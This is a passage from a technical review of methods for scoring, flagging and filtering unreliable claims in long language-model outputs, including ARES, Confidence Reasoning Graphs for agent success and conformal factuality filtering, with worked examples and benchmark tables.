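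The method can also overstate certainty. If one answer is "1926" and nine are "the 1920s", there is only one root and the uncertainty is again zero. The answers agree on the decade but give little support to the exact year. Self-consistency uses entailment in the other direction, which is safer for scoring separate claims. An answer of "1926" supports the claim "in the 1920s", but an answer of "the 1920s" doesn't support "1926".

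Dong and colleagues describe two obstacles to using their method on long texts. First, a program would have to match claims across answers that split, merge or rephrase them. Graph Uncertainty's merging step is already meant to do this. Second, the method needs a probability for each answer, and a long text's probability depends heavily on its length and wording. Replacing these probabilities with counts would avoid the second problem, but comparing all the claims would still take a lot of computation.

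### Asking about each claim separately

Fan and colleagues' method, interrogative uncertainty quantification, addresses invented but consistent biographies by taking each claim out of its original context. The model writes up to three questions about each claim and answers each question several times in a separate session. It then estimates how much these answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. The claim's faithfulness, $F$, is one minus the average contradiction.

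An early error can lead to later ones, so the method also adds up doubt from preceding claims:

$$W(c_i)=\sum_{j\le i}\big(1-F(c_j)\big)e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

Here $c_i$ is the $i$th claim in the response, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the effect of an earlier claim fades. If the first claim has a faithfulness of 0.2, it adds 0.8 to its own doubt and a smaller amount to the doubt of each later claim.

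The published uncertainty score is the product of $W$ and self-consistency. But self-consistency rises with confidence and $W$ rises with doubt, so the formula as written gives a claim a higher uncertainty score when more answers support it. The code presumably reverses one of the terms.

The method's average AUROC was 0.864 on biographies and 0.740 on LongFact, compared with 0.833 and 0.723 for self-consistency. Most of this gain came from the questions. In a test of four models on biographies, adding the questions raised the average from about 0.825 to 0.849, and carrying doubt forward from earlier claims raised it further to 0.856.

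Bouchard and colleagues also turned each claim into a question, but had much less success. They measured only whether the answers agreed with each other, and their best version had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.65, depending on the model and dataset. They give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, including comedian and writer, so disagreement doesn't indicate an error. If the model always answers "comedian", the claim gets a high score even though no answer confirms that Ryan was an actor. Fan and colleagues compare the answers with the original claims and combine the result with self-consistency, which probably explains much of the difference.

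Fan and colleagues generated 10,433 extra questions and 31,299 answers to check 4,759 claims from GPT-4o's biographies. The full method uses about 47% more tokens than Graph Uncertainty, and it can't detect an error that the model repeats when asked directly.

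## Claims that depend on earlier claims

Language models often derive one claim from others. For example, a response might say that the fictional chemist Elena Varga was born in 1921 and won a prize in 1958, then conclude that she was 36 or 37 when she won it. If she was actually born in 1920, the arithmetic is correct, but the answer should be 37 or 38.

A step is valid if it follows from the claims before it. It is sound if it is valid and every claim it relies on is also sound, back to the facts the checker accepts as given. An unsound conclusion can still be true.

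Graphs that link claims in pairs represent such steps badly. Neither date alone entails Varga's age, so a relation model would probably label both pairs neutral, and the graph would not link them. A factor graph also passes information in both directions, so a conclusion that looks true can raise the probability of its premises. This can help estimate whether claims are true, but a step's soundness depends only on its premises. Representing reasoning therefore requires directed links from a set of premises to the step they support, as in the deducibility graphs that some methods use when removing claims.

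Errors that carry forward seem to be common in long chains of reasoning. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 4.5 to label the reasoning of three models. In a Llama model's reasoning, 39% of steps introduced an error, but at 59% of steps the reasoning as a whole had gone wrong. For a DeepSeek model, the shares were 14% and 28%.

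Test sets differ in how they label steps that depend on an earlier mistake. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts every step derived from a mistake as incorrect. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about audio, counts a later step as incorrect if it uses the mistake to advance the argument, but a step that only restates the current position can still count as correct. The same detector can therefore score differently depending on the convention.

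Ordinary checkers often fail to flag steps that follow validly from false premises. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on incorrect solutions to school maths problems in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025). When the model received the whole solution so far, it identified only 12% of the valid steps with false premises. The researchers then had the model list each step's premises and check the step against those alone. A program followed the links between steps to find those that depended on an error. This raised the share identified to 58%, but accuracy on correct steps fell from 97% to 89%. Because the verdicts are yes or no, wrongly marking one step as an error also causes every later step that depends on it to be flagged.

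### A three-step chain

Probabilities make the verdicts less brittle. Suppose step 1 is sound with probability 0.9. If the checker keeps step 1 as a premise, it gives step 2 a probability of 0.9. Without step 1, it gives step 2 only 0.2, because the other facts still offer a little support. Step 3 depends on step 2 in the same way, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1:

$$\text{step 2: } 0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.2=0.83$$

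$$\text{step 3: } 0.83\times0.9+0.17\times0.1\approx0.76$$

A checker that assumes all earlier steps are true would report 0.9 for every step. If the chain continued with seven more steps like step 3, the tenth step would have a probability of 0.56.

The probability that all three steps are sound is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. Multiplying the three scores (0.9, 0.83 and 0.76) gives 0.57, which is too low because the scores for steps 2 and 3 already include the doubt about step 1.

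### How ARES scores a chain

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) extends this calculation to chains in which a step can depend on any combination of earlier claims. Its method, ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), separates base claims, which the checker takes as given, from claims the model derives.

ARES needs an entailment model to estimate the probability that a set of premises entails a claim. For example, given that Sarah put on running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk as the sun was setting, the model might return 0.85 for the claim that she is going for an evening run. To get this probability, You and colleagues prompt a language model to choose one of seven labels, from "Very Likely" to "Very Unlikely", and convert the label into a fixed number.

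With $n$ base claims, the score of the $k$th derived claim is

$$\tau_k=\sum_{\alpha}\mathcal{E}\big(C(\alpha),C_{n+k}\big)\Pr[\alpha]$$

Here $\alpha$ is one choice of which earlier claims to keep, $C(\alpha)$ is the set of claims kept, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the entailment model. The number of choices doubles with every extra claim, so ARES estimates the sum by sampling:

1. It keeps each base claim with a set probability, which was 0.95 in the main tests.
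2. It computes the probability that the kept claims entail the first derived claim.
3. It keeps that claim with the same probability and otherwise drops it.
4. It does the same for each later claim, using whatever it has kept so far.
5. It repeats the whole procedure many times and averages the entailment probabilities for each claim.

In the three-step chain, one run might drop step 1, give step 2 a probability of 0.2 and drop it too, then give step 3 a probability of 0.1. Most runs keep all three steps, and the average probabilities for steps 2 and 3 approach 0.83 and 0.76.

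In ARES, later claims never change the score of an earlier one, whereas in BTProp's tree, related statements can raise or lower the original claim's score. The ARES approach protects correct steps from later errors, but it also ignores any evidence that later steps provide about earlier ones. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a plausible step may look suspicious only once its consequences appear.

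### What the guarantee covers

You and colleagues prove that for a chain with $m$ derived claims, it is enough to run the procedure

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

times. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated score is then within $\varepsilon$ of the exact $\tau_k$. For ten steps, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both set to 0.1, this takes 265 runs.

The exact $\tau_k$ is an average of the entailment model's outputs, so the guarantee covers only random error from sampling. If the entailment model gives every step a probability of 1, every score is exactly 1 and the guarantee holds, even if the chain is nonsense. You et al. describe their method as giving "certified statistical guarantees" of soundness, but the method measures soundness only by the entailment model's outputs.

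The program stores its results, so in tests it needed only 3% to 31% of the number of model calls given by the formula. Fewer runs may also be enough, since cutting them from 265 to 17 lowered F1 by 0.045 on one test set and by about 0.02 or less on the other three.

### Where ARES helps

You et al. used four test sets. PRMBench contains maths solutions with errors that a language model inserted, and DeltaBench contains long chains of reasoning. They built the other two. ClaimTrees has chains of made-up rules, such as "if I have H3, I can derive AZ", and CaptainCookRecipes has cooking steps that must follow a certain order. In both, they removed a rule or an ingredient, so the step that needs it is unsound, and so is every step that depends on that step.

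The table gives results with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the entailment model. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps.

| Test set | ARES | Each step against all earlier claims | Each step against base claims only | Whole chain in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.484 | 0.643 |
| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.594 | 0.381 |
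| ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.619 | 0.628 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.589 | 0.530 |

Four other baselines, which compare claims in pairs, did worse than ARES on every set. ARES averaged 72.1% in the tests by You and colleagues, an improvement of 8.2 points, but most of the improvement comes from ClaimTrees. On PRMBench and DeltaBench, ARES and the best baseline differ by less than one point. According to You and colleagues, this is because natural chains contain few propagated errors and the labels don't always mark them. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the rates that Lu and colleagues found.

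ARES has its clearest advantage on long ClaimTrees chains. These results are for a version that always keeps the base claims:

| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Each step against all earlier claims | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Whole chain in one prompt | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

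If half the steps are sound, a detector that accepts every step scores 0.33, so the method in the second row is almost useless at 50 steps. In one example, a step used a missing rule to derive SG, and the next step used a real rule to derive C6 from SG. The checker that assumed all earlier claims were true scored the second step 1, while ARES scored it 0.

The test suits ARES very well because the labels follow the same definition of soundness that ARES tries to compute. The test also suggests that averaging over many combinations adds little here. You et al. tried an entailment model that answered only yes or no. If the program also keeps all the base claims, ARES becomes a filter that goes through the chain once and drops every step that fails. This filter's macro-F1 was within 0.03 of the full method's at every length, so most of the gain comes from removing bad premises. Graded probabilities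 may matter more in ordinary language, where entailment is less clear-cut.

A test on PRMBench gives some evidence that the benefit extends beyond made-up rules. The task was to choose between a correct solution and an altered one by comparing the scores of their final steps. ARES chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 24% for the checker that assumes all earlier claims are true. Guessing would give 50%, so the 24% probably reflects ties in which both final steps got the same score. When the solutions were compared by the average score of all their steps, that checker did better than ARES, 79% to 73%.

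### When the entailment model is wrong

ARES doesn't correct the entailment model's errors, and it can spread them to later steps. If step 1 of the three-step chain is false but the entailment model gives it 0.9, the scores are still 0.9, 0.83 and 0.76, and the error goes undetected. If all three steps are sound but the model gives step 1 a score of 0.1, the scores for steps 2 and 3 fall to 0.27 and 0.32, so one mistake makes all three look unsound. A checker that assumes earlier steps are true would flag only step 1.

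You et al. found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, often accepted steps it should have rejected. With this model, ARES had a macro-F1 of 0.498 on DeltaBench, compared with 0.579 for checking each step against the base claims only. Pandit et al. saw the same weakness in larger models when they tested 29 verifiers on solutions to olympiad problems. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56% on individual steps and Llama 3.3 70B had 54%, while guessing would give 50%. The best verifier, GPT-5, reached 87%.

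An entailment model can also accept a step because the conclusion is believable. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models whether the conclusion of a short argument follows from its premises. For example, "no dogs are cats" and "no canines are cats" do not imply that some dogs are canines, although the conclusion is true. Accuracy for Qwen2.5 32B was:

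| Argument | Conclusion true in reality | Conclusion false in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid | 68% | 98% |

Prompting the model to reason step by step raised the two low figures to 93% and 87%. ClaimTrees can't expose this bias, because the model has no prior beliefs about whether SG leads to C6. In an ordinary response, the model could accept a familiar claim even if its stated premises don't support it.

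Converting labels to numbers can also cause errors. "Likely" becomes 0.8, regardless of how often claims with that label are true. If each step in a chain can be true only if the previous one is, and the model rates ten correct steps "Likely", the tenth scores 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11.

### From single steps to a whole task

A checker that needs only one verdict for a whole argument can check the validity of each step separately, because the argument is sound if the given facts are right and every step is valid. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses this to check mathematical proofs. A language model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and links each module to the earlier results it uses. It then checks each module, assuming those results are correct.

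In one case, this exposed a lemma that misused an earlier result. That result was that a set cannot contain both $d$ and $-d$, but the lemma relied on it as proof that all the set's nonzero elements have the same sign. With GPT-5.4 mini, the modular method found around 90% of the errors in competition proofs. Checking the whole proof with a single prompt found about as many but raised more false alarms. On longer research papers with known errors, the modular method found more errors than the single prompt.

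The verdict still depends on the starting facts. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes fast checks that run while a model is reasoning, and notes that local checks can't establish that a solution starts from valid premises.

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, apply a similar idea to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. The claim to check is that the agent accomplished its task, and the evidence comes from the record of its actions and their results. The method has four steps:

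1. A model splits the claim into subclaims that are each necessary and together sufficient for success. It can split these further, or restate a general subclaim in terms of the specific task, up to five levels deep.
2. The model lists relevant events from the record and cites the steps where they occurred. It labels each event as supporting a subclaim, undermining it or leaving it unverified.
3. In separate prompts, a model gives a confidence for each of the lowest-level subclaims, called leaves.
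4. The program multiplies the leaf confidences to get the probability of success.

Suppose an agent has to fix a loop that skips the last item in a list. One leaf might be that the repaired loop processes every item exactly once. If the agent runs the repaired function and gets the right result, that step supports the leaf.

Multiplying the leaves' probabilities assumes that the leaves are independent given the record. Five leaves at 0.9 give 0.59, but if they can depend on each other in any way, the probability that all five are true could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. When one early mistake could make several leaves false, the product counts the same doubt several times, as it did with the three scores in the earlier chain. King and colleagues give the exact formula, which multiplies each leaf's probability given that all the previous leaves are true, but they don't use it because those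 probabilities are harder to estimate.

### Missing evidence and evidence of failure

In the loop example, the agent also tries to run the project's test suite but gives up when a required package fails to install. The tests neither passed nor failed, so this event gets the label "unverified". King and colleagues include this label because agents often stop before confirming that an action worked.

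The prompt for scoring a leaf instructs the model to estimate how likely a claim is to be true when the agent never checked it, with 50% as a reference point, rather than treat the claim as false. If two other leaves each have a confidence of 0.95, an unverified leaf at 0.5 gives a 45% probability of success. If a test had failed and the leaf had a confidence of 0.1, the probability would be 9%.

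Multiplying the leaf probabilities can erase this distinction when several leaves are unverified. Five leaves at 0.5 each give a 3% probability of success, even with no evidence that anything went wrong. This may be one reason the method underestimated success on a test of office tasks. Agents succeeded 39% of the time, but the average estimate was 15% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the scoring model.

A graph that leaves out part of the record can also make a success look like a failure. In one example, an agent tried to create a support case with a status that the system rejected, then corrected it and completed the task. The graph included the rejected attempt but not the correction. The leaf about following system policies got a confidence of 0.10, which pulled the final estimate down to 0.08. A user could trace the low score to that leaf and find the correction in the record, but the number alone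 would be misleading.

### Better calibration, but not better ranking

King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 agent records from software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified), office tasks (EnterpriseOps-Gym) and long tasks with supplied instructions (SkillsBench). These results use Qwen-3.8 27B as the scoring model. Each cell shows the calibration error (lower is better), then the AUROC for ranking successes above failures.

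| Method | Software repairs | Office tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for one overall confidence | 0.18 / 0.66 | 0.49 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.65 |
| Probability of the agent's final action | 0.10 / 0.47 | 0.22 / 0.61 | 0.16 / 0.46 |
| Confidence Reasoning Graph | 0.09 / 0.57 | 0.13 / 0.62 | 0.11 / 0.65 |

The graph's estimates were much better calibrated than a single overall confidence, but they ranked the software repairs less well and the other tasks about equally well. Each estimate cost $0.04 to $0.07, while the agent's own work cost $0.15 to $1.06 on average.

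The improvement required scoring the leaves separately and multiplying the scores, as well as building the graph. On development data, this gave a calibration error of 0.10. Asking for one confidence after showing the model the finished graph gave 0.35, and only advising the model to reason in that way gave 0.38. Multiplication also gave better calibration than two other ways of combining the scores. With the same graphs and leaf scores, the calibration error on office tasks was 0.13 for the product, 0.28 for the lowest leaf score and 0.51 for the average. However, the lowest leaf score ranked the records better than the product, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.67.

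The product's good calibration may come partly from errors that cancel out. Language model judges rated only 42% to 64% of the subclaims in Qwen's graphs for office tasks as necessary for success. Multiplying by the confidence in an unnecessary subclaim makes the estimate too low, which can offset leaf scores that are too high.

A simpler correction achieves much of the same effect when labelled examples are available. King and colleagues rescaled the single overall confidence with one number fitted to the development data, which reduced its calibration error on office tasks from 0.49 to 0.16. The same rescaling reduced the graph's error from 0.13 to 0.07.

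The graph's Brier scores were 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 on the three test sets. Predicting each set's overall success rate for every record would have scored about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25. Users rarely know that rate in advance, so an estimate that gets close to it without labelled data is useful. But the method adds little information about which of the agent's attempts succeeded.

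## Removing or correcting flagged claims

Once a detector has scored the claims in a response, a program can mark the doubtful ones, delete them, or have a language model rewrite them. Marking leaves the wording unchanged. Deleting and rewriting can remove errors, but they can also damage correct parts of the response.

### Choosing a threshold

To delete claims, a program needs a threshold, and every threshold trades false claims left in against true claims lost. Take the seven claims in the biography of the fictional chemist Elena Varga. Suppose a detector gives the four true claims scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the three false ones 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3:

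| Keep claims that score above | False claims left in | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 2 |

If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the best threshold depends only on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose leaving in a false claim is $c$ times as bad as losing a true one. Keeping a claim with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $c(1-p)$, and deleting it has an expected cost of $p$, so the program should keep the claim if

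$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If keeping a false claim is as bad as removing a true one, the threshold for keeping a claim is a 0.5 probability that it is true. If keeping a false claim is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. FactReasoner's cutoff of 0.5 therefore treats the two errors as equally bad, which is probably wrong for medical advice. Most of the scores in the earlier sections are not calibrated well enough for thresholds calculated this way, so programs usually set the threshold using labelled examples.

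### Uncertainty-aware decoding

In *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, Jiang and colleagues use their claim scores to write a new response, a procedure they call uncertainty-aware decoding. After merging and scoring the claims from several answers, the program drops those that score below a threshold chosen on a small set of training examples. The model then combines the remaining claims into one text.

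They tested this on biographies of 180 people, using GPT-3.5 for every step and five answers per person. For the same number of claims, filtering raised factual precision by up to 18% over the model's single most likely answer. It also outperformed Chain-of-Verification, in which the model checks its own draft by writing and answering questions about it. Most of the gain in precision came from filtering itself, since filtering with plain self-consistency also produced it. Scoring claims by closeness instead added another 2% to 4%. At 95% precision, the system could write 70% more true claims with closeness than with the best competing score.

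Because closeness produces fewer ties than self-consistency, it also offers more thresholds to choose from.

Combining several answers gave better results when the user wanted a long text, but filtering a single answer gave the highest precision.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* repeated the filtering step with newer models. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. For every 100 claims, that works out as follows:

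| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Original claims | 72 | 28 |
| Kept | 45 | 5 |
| Deleted | 27 | 23 |

The filter removed four-fifths of the false claims, but more than half of the claims it removed were true. Across five models and two datasets, filtering by average entailment generally gave the largest gains, and filtering by graph scores gave slightly smaller ones.

Dropping a fixed share of claims doesn't control how many errors remain. The same cut could leave 10% of the remaining claims false for one model and 20% for another.

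### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the threshold so that a set share of responses, such as 90%, contain no false claims after filtering. They start from prompts for which people have labelled every claim in the model's answer as true or false.

For each labelled answer $i$, let $r_i$ be the highest score of any false claim in that answer. If the program keeps only claims that score above the threshold, $r_i$ is the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. In the Varga biography, $r_i$ is 0.7. If an answer has no false claims, any threshold is safe, so $r_i$ is minus infinity.

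The program sorts these values from smallest to largest and uses the $k$th as the threshold for new answers, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled examples, $\alpha$ is the error target, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and a target of 10%, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest value.

The proof is short. A new answer also has a value $r_{100}$, which is unknown because its claims have not been labelled. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the 99 others, $r_{100}$ is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list (ignoring ties). With probability 90/100 it takes one of the first 90 places, in which case it is no higher than the threshold, and the threshold removes every false claim from the new answer.

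This argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so the guarantee holds whether the score comes from self-consistency, a factor graph or a random number generator. Better scores only increase how much text is kept. Joint inference is useful here only if it keeps more true claims at the same target.

The method takes its name from conformal prediction, which normally returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so Mohri and Hashimoto treat each text as standing for the set of all statements that entail it. Deleting a claim makes the text less specific and the set larger, so deleting enough claims makes the set include the truth.

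They tested this with GPT-4 on 50 prompts each from FActScore, Natural Questions and MATH, a collection of competition problems. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. They scored each claim by self-consistency over five other answers and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties.

On biographies, about a quarter of the original answers were free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points, and on MATH, removing only a tenth produced a similar gain.

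### What the guarantee leaves open

The 90% is an average over prompts like the labelled ones. If three-quarters of the prompts are about famous people and the rest are about obscure ones, filtering could succeed on 97% of the first group and 69% of the second and still average 90%. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for subgroups of prompts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses each prompt's vector to predict how strict the threshold should be for that prompt, rescales the scores accordingly, and calibrates the result on separate examples.

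The 90% is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples. With 99 examples, the true success rate for a given set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. With fewer than nine examples, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the only safe rule is to delete every claim.

A claim counts as false if it is labeled false. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective statements as acceptable, so the filter may keep them. The proof also assumes that the model neither adds nor drops anything when it merges the remaining claims into a text.

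Most importantly, the guarantee doesn't cover how much text survives. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how often this happens with GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B. The models could run up to three searches before answering questions from three datasets. For each dataset and model, the researchers split 60 answers into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and repeated the split 100 times. At a target of 95%, the results were:

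| Model | Questions | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Share of those answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| | Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| | TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| | Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| | TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

Before filtering, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's answers to Natural Questions were fully supported. After filtering, 83% of the answers were empty, and only about 15% were both non-empty and fully supported. The official success rate was about 98% because empty answers counted as successes. Of the non-empty answers, 11% still contained an unsupported claim, more than twice the 5% target.

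The score probably causes much of this loss. It multiplies the similarity between a passage and the search query by the similarity between the passage and the claim, then takes the highest product. Similar wording is weak evidence of support, so true and false claims get similar scores and the threshold has to be high. The small calibration set makes this worse. With 30 examples and a target of 95%, $k$ is 30, so the one answer with the most convincing false claim sets the threshold for all the others.

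*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested filtering on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, with searches that build on earlier results. Raising the factuality target from 90% to 95% reduced the share of claims kept from between 20% and 60% to between 4% and 31%, depending on the model and dataset.

### When new answers differ from the labelled ones

The guarantee fails if new answers come from a different source than the labelled examples. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this by filtering answers from small open models with a threshold calibrated on GPT-4's answers. The share of answers without false claims fell below the target, especially at strict targets and on mathematics. Some scores appeared to work with one model, but filtering with them kept few true claims, and the results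 changed with a different model. A company that updates its model would therefore need to label new examples.

They also replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones written by another model. The more claims they replaced, the further factuality fell below the target. Adding false claims to the calibration answers restored the guarantee only if they added enough. When they replaced a quarter of the test claims but only a tenth of the calibration claims, factuality remained far below the target. Replacing the same share in both sets restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

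Chen and colleagues also measured usefulness by checking whether the remaining text contained enough correct information to answer the question. Larger language models did not consistently produce better scores for the filter. A relation model with 184 million parameters that compared each claim with the whole reference text matched or outperformed prompted language models on biographies, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

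### Why filtering breaks an argument

Filtering claims one at a time can remove a premise and keep the conclusion. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give an example in which four points lie on a line and the task is to find $p+q$. The model's solution has eight steps. The risks in the last column are invented for illustration, and a higher number means more doubt:

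| Step | Relies on | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The slope is −3/2 | | 0 |
| 2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2) | | 0.4 |
| 3. So −3/2 = −9/(p − 2) | 1, 2 | 0.2 |
| 4. So p = 8 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 5. The slope is also (q + 5)/11 | | 0.2 |
| 6. So −3/2 = (q + 5)/11 | 1, 5 | 0.2 |
| 7. So q = −16.5 (false) | 6 | 0.6 |
| 8. So p + q = −8.5 (false) | 4, 7 | 0.8 |

In step 7, the model didn't subtract 5, and the correct value of $q$ is −21.5. A filter that keeps every step with a risk of at most 0.2 removes both false steps. But it also removes step 2 and keeps step 3, whose equation depends on it, so a reader can't follow the argument although every remaining statement is true.

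Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require more than true claims. They call an ordered list of claims coherently factual if each claim follows from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. They do not formally define "follows from", because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be to a schoolchild.

### The deducibility graph

The "relies on" column defines a deducibility graph, with an arrow from each premise to the steps that use it. A step's ancestors are all the steps it relies on, directly or through other steps. For example, the ancestors of step 4 are steps 1, 2 and 3.

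An ideal graph would link every justified step to the accepted facts. A program could then filter the output simply by keeping exactly the steps linked to those facts. But building such a graph would require already knowing which steps are correct.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues instead have GPT-4o list the earlier steps that each step needs. The resulting graph is approximate and doesn't show which steps are wrong, but it only has to meet two conditions. First, if a set of steps contains no errors and includes every earlier step that its members depend on in the graph, it must make sense in any order that puts each step after those it depends on. Second, if such a set does contain an error, adding more steps must not repair it. The graph may include unnecessary dependencies, but they make the filter delete more steps.

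### Filtering whole branches

The filter works on sets of steps instead of single steps:

1. It computes a risk for each step, which is the share of five other answers that don't contain it.
2. It tries each risk in the solution as a cutoff and selects the steps at or below it.
3. It goes through the selected steps in order and removes any step that lacks an ancestor.
4. It records what remains as the candidate output for that cutoff.

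At a cutoff of 0.2, only steps 1, 5 and 6 of the line problem remain. Step 3 is removed because step 2 is missing, and step 4 is removed because step 3 is missing. At 0.4, the first six steps remain, which is the best possible result. At 0.6, step 7, which is false, is also kept.

Calibration works as before, but in reverse because the scores now measure risk. For each labelled solution, the program finds the lowest cutoff at which the candidate output contains an error, which is 0.6 in this example. With 99 labelled solutions and an error target of 10%, it takes the 10th smallest of these values and uses the largest cutoff below it for each new solution. A new solution's own value is at least as high as the 10th smallest with 90% probability, in which case its output is coherently factual.

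The lower limit of 90% holds even if the graphs are bad, as long as people judge the candidate outputs directly. Good graphs matter for the upper limit, which prevents the filter from being much stricter than the user asked. Labelling every candidate takes a lot of work, so the researchers also used a less laborious method in which annotators judged whether each step would be correct if its ancestors were, and a program derived the labels for whole outputs from the graph. Calibrating with these derived labels still met the target on MATH when people checked the outputs directly.

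A step's risk can also depend on the steps derived from it. In this version, the new risk is the average of the step's own risk and the median risk of all the steps that rely on it. The risk of step 2 falls from 0.4 to 0.3, because the model's other answers usually contain the equations derived from it. But the risk of step 4, which is correct, rises from 0.2 to 0.5, because only the false final answer relies on it. In ARES, by contrast, later steps never affect earlier ones.

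### Results on mathematics

On the MATH problems from Mohri and Hashimoto's study, the filter reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90%. Filtering steps separately missed the coherence target. Filtering steps separately and then deleting those without premises produced coherent outputs, but it overshot the target and so deleted more than necessary.

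The graph has to match how the steps of the argument actually depend on each other. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried a chain in which each step relies on the one before it. On MATH, the chain kept fewer claims at most of the targets, because removing a doubtful step also removes everything after it. In the line problem, it would delete steps 5 and 6 along with step 2. The chain did better on FELM, a set of verbal reasoning problems, than on MATH, probably because steps in those arguments more often rely on the one before.

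Coherent outputs were also easier for language models to grade as right or wrong, but they weren't more complete. At a 90% target, 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as with separate filtering.

A filtered solution can be a starting point for a better one. The researchers gave GPT the original problem with the filtered solution and asked it to fill in the gaps. Without filtering, 28% of its answers were wrong:

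| Error target | Wrong after coherent filtering | Wrong after separate filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 11% | 17% |
| 15% | 14% | 19% |

At the strictest target, filtering claims separately barely helped, presumably because it left fragments that the model couldn't build on. This is some of the clearest evidence that links between claims are useful, though the set of problems was small. The guarantee doesn't cover the completed answers, which contain new, uncalibrated steps.

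The method suits reasoning much better than description. The researchers' deducibility graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained loops, because a person's birthplace, for example, can't be deduced from their profession. GPT-4o also had trouble with long solutions with many claims.

### Learning the scores and filtering earlier

How much text remains after filtering depends on the risk scores, and the original scores are crude. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that filtering with the original scores removes up to 60% of true claims at error targets below 10%. The paper's method learns a score from several features of each claim.

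Training requires measuring how a small change in the score affects the number of true claims kept, but the original filter either keeps a claim or removes it, so that number changes in jumps. Hittesdorf and colleagues replace each jump with a gradual change. For example, a claim just above the cutoff might be 40% kept, and a claim whose ancestors are mostly removed is mostly removed too. After training, they use the learned score in the original filter and calibrate as usual, which preserves the guarantee.

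The tests used 202 MATH problems solved by GPT-5-mini and 710 problems from FELM. The learned score kept up to 141% more claims than the old score on MATH and up to 61% more on FELM. Because a filter can keep at most 100% of claims, the old score must have kept less than 42% in the case with the largest gain. The learned score is only a logistic regression, so a simple combination of signals can recover much of the text that the old score removed.

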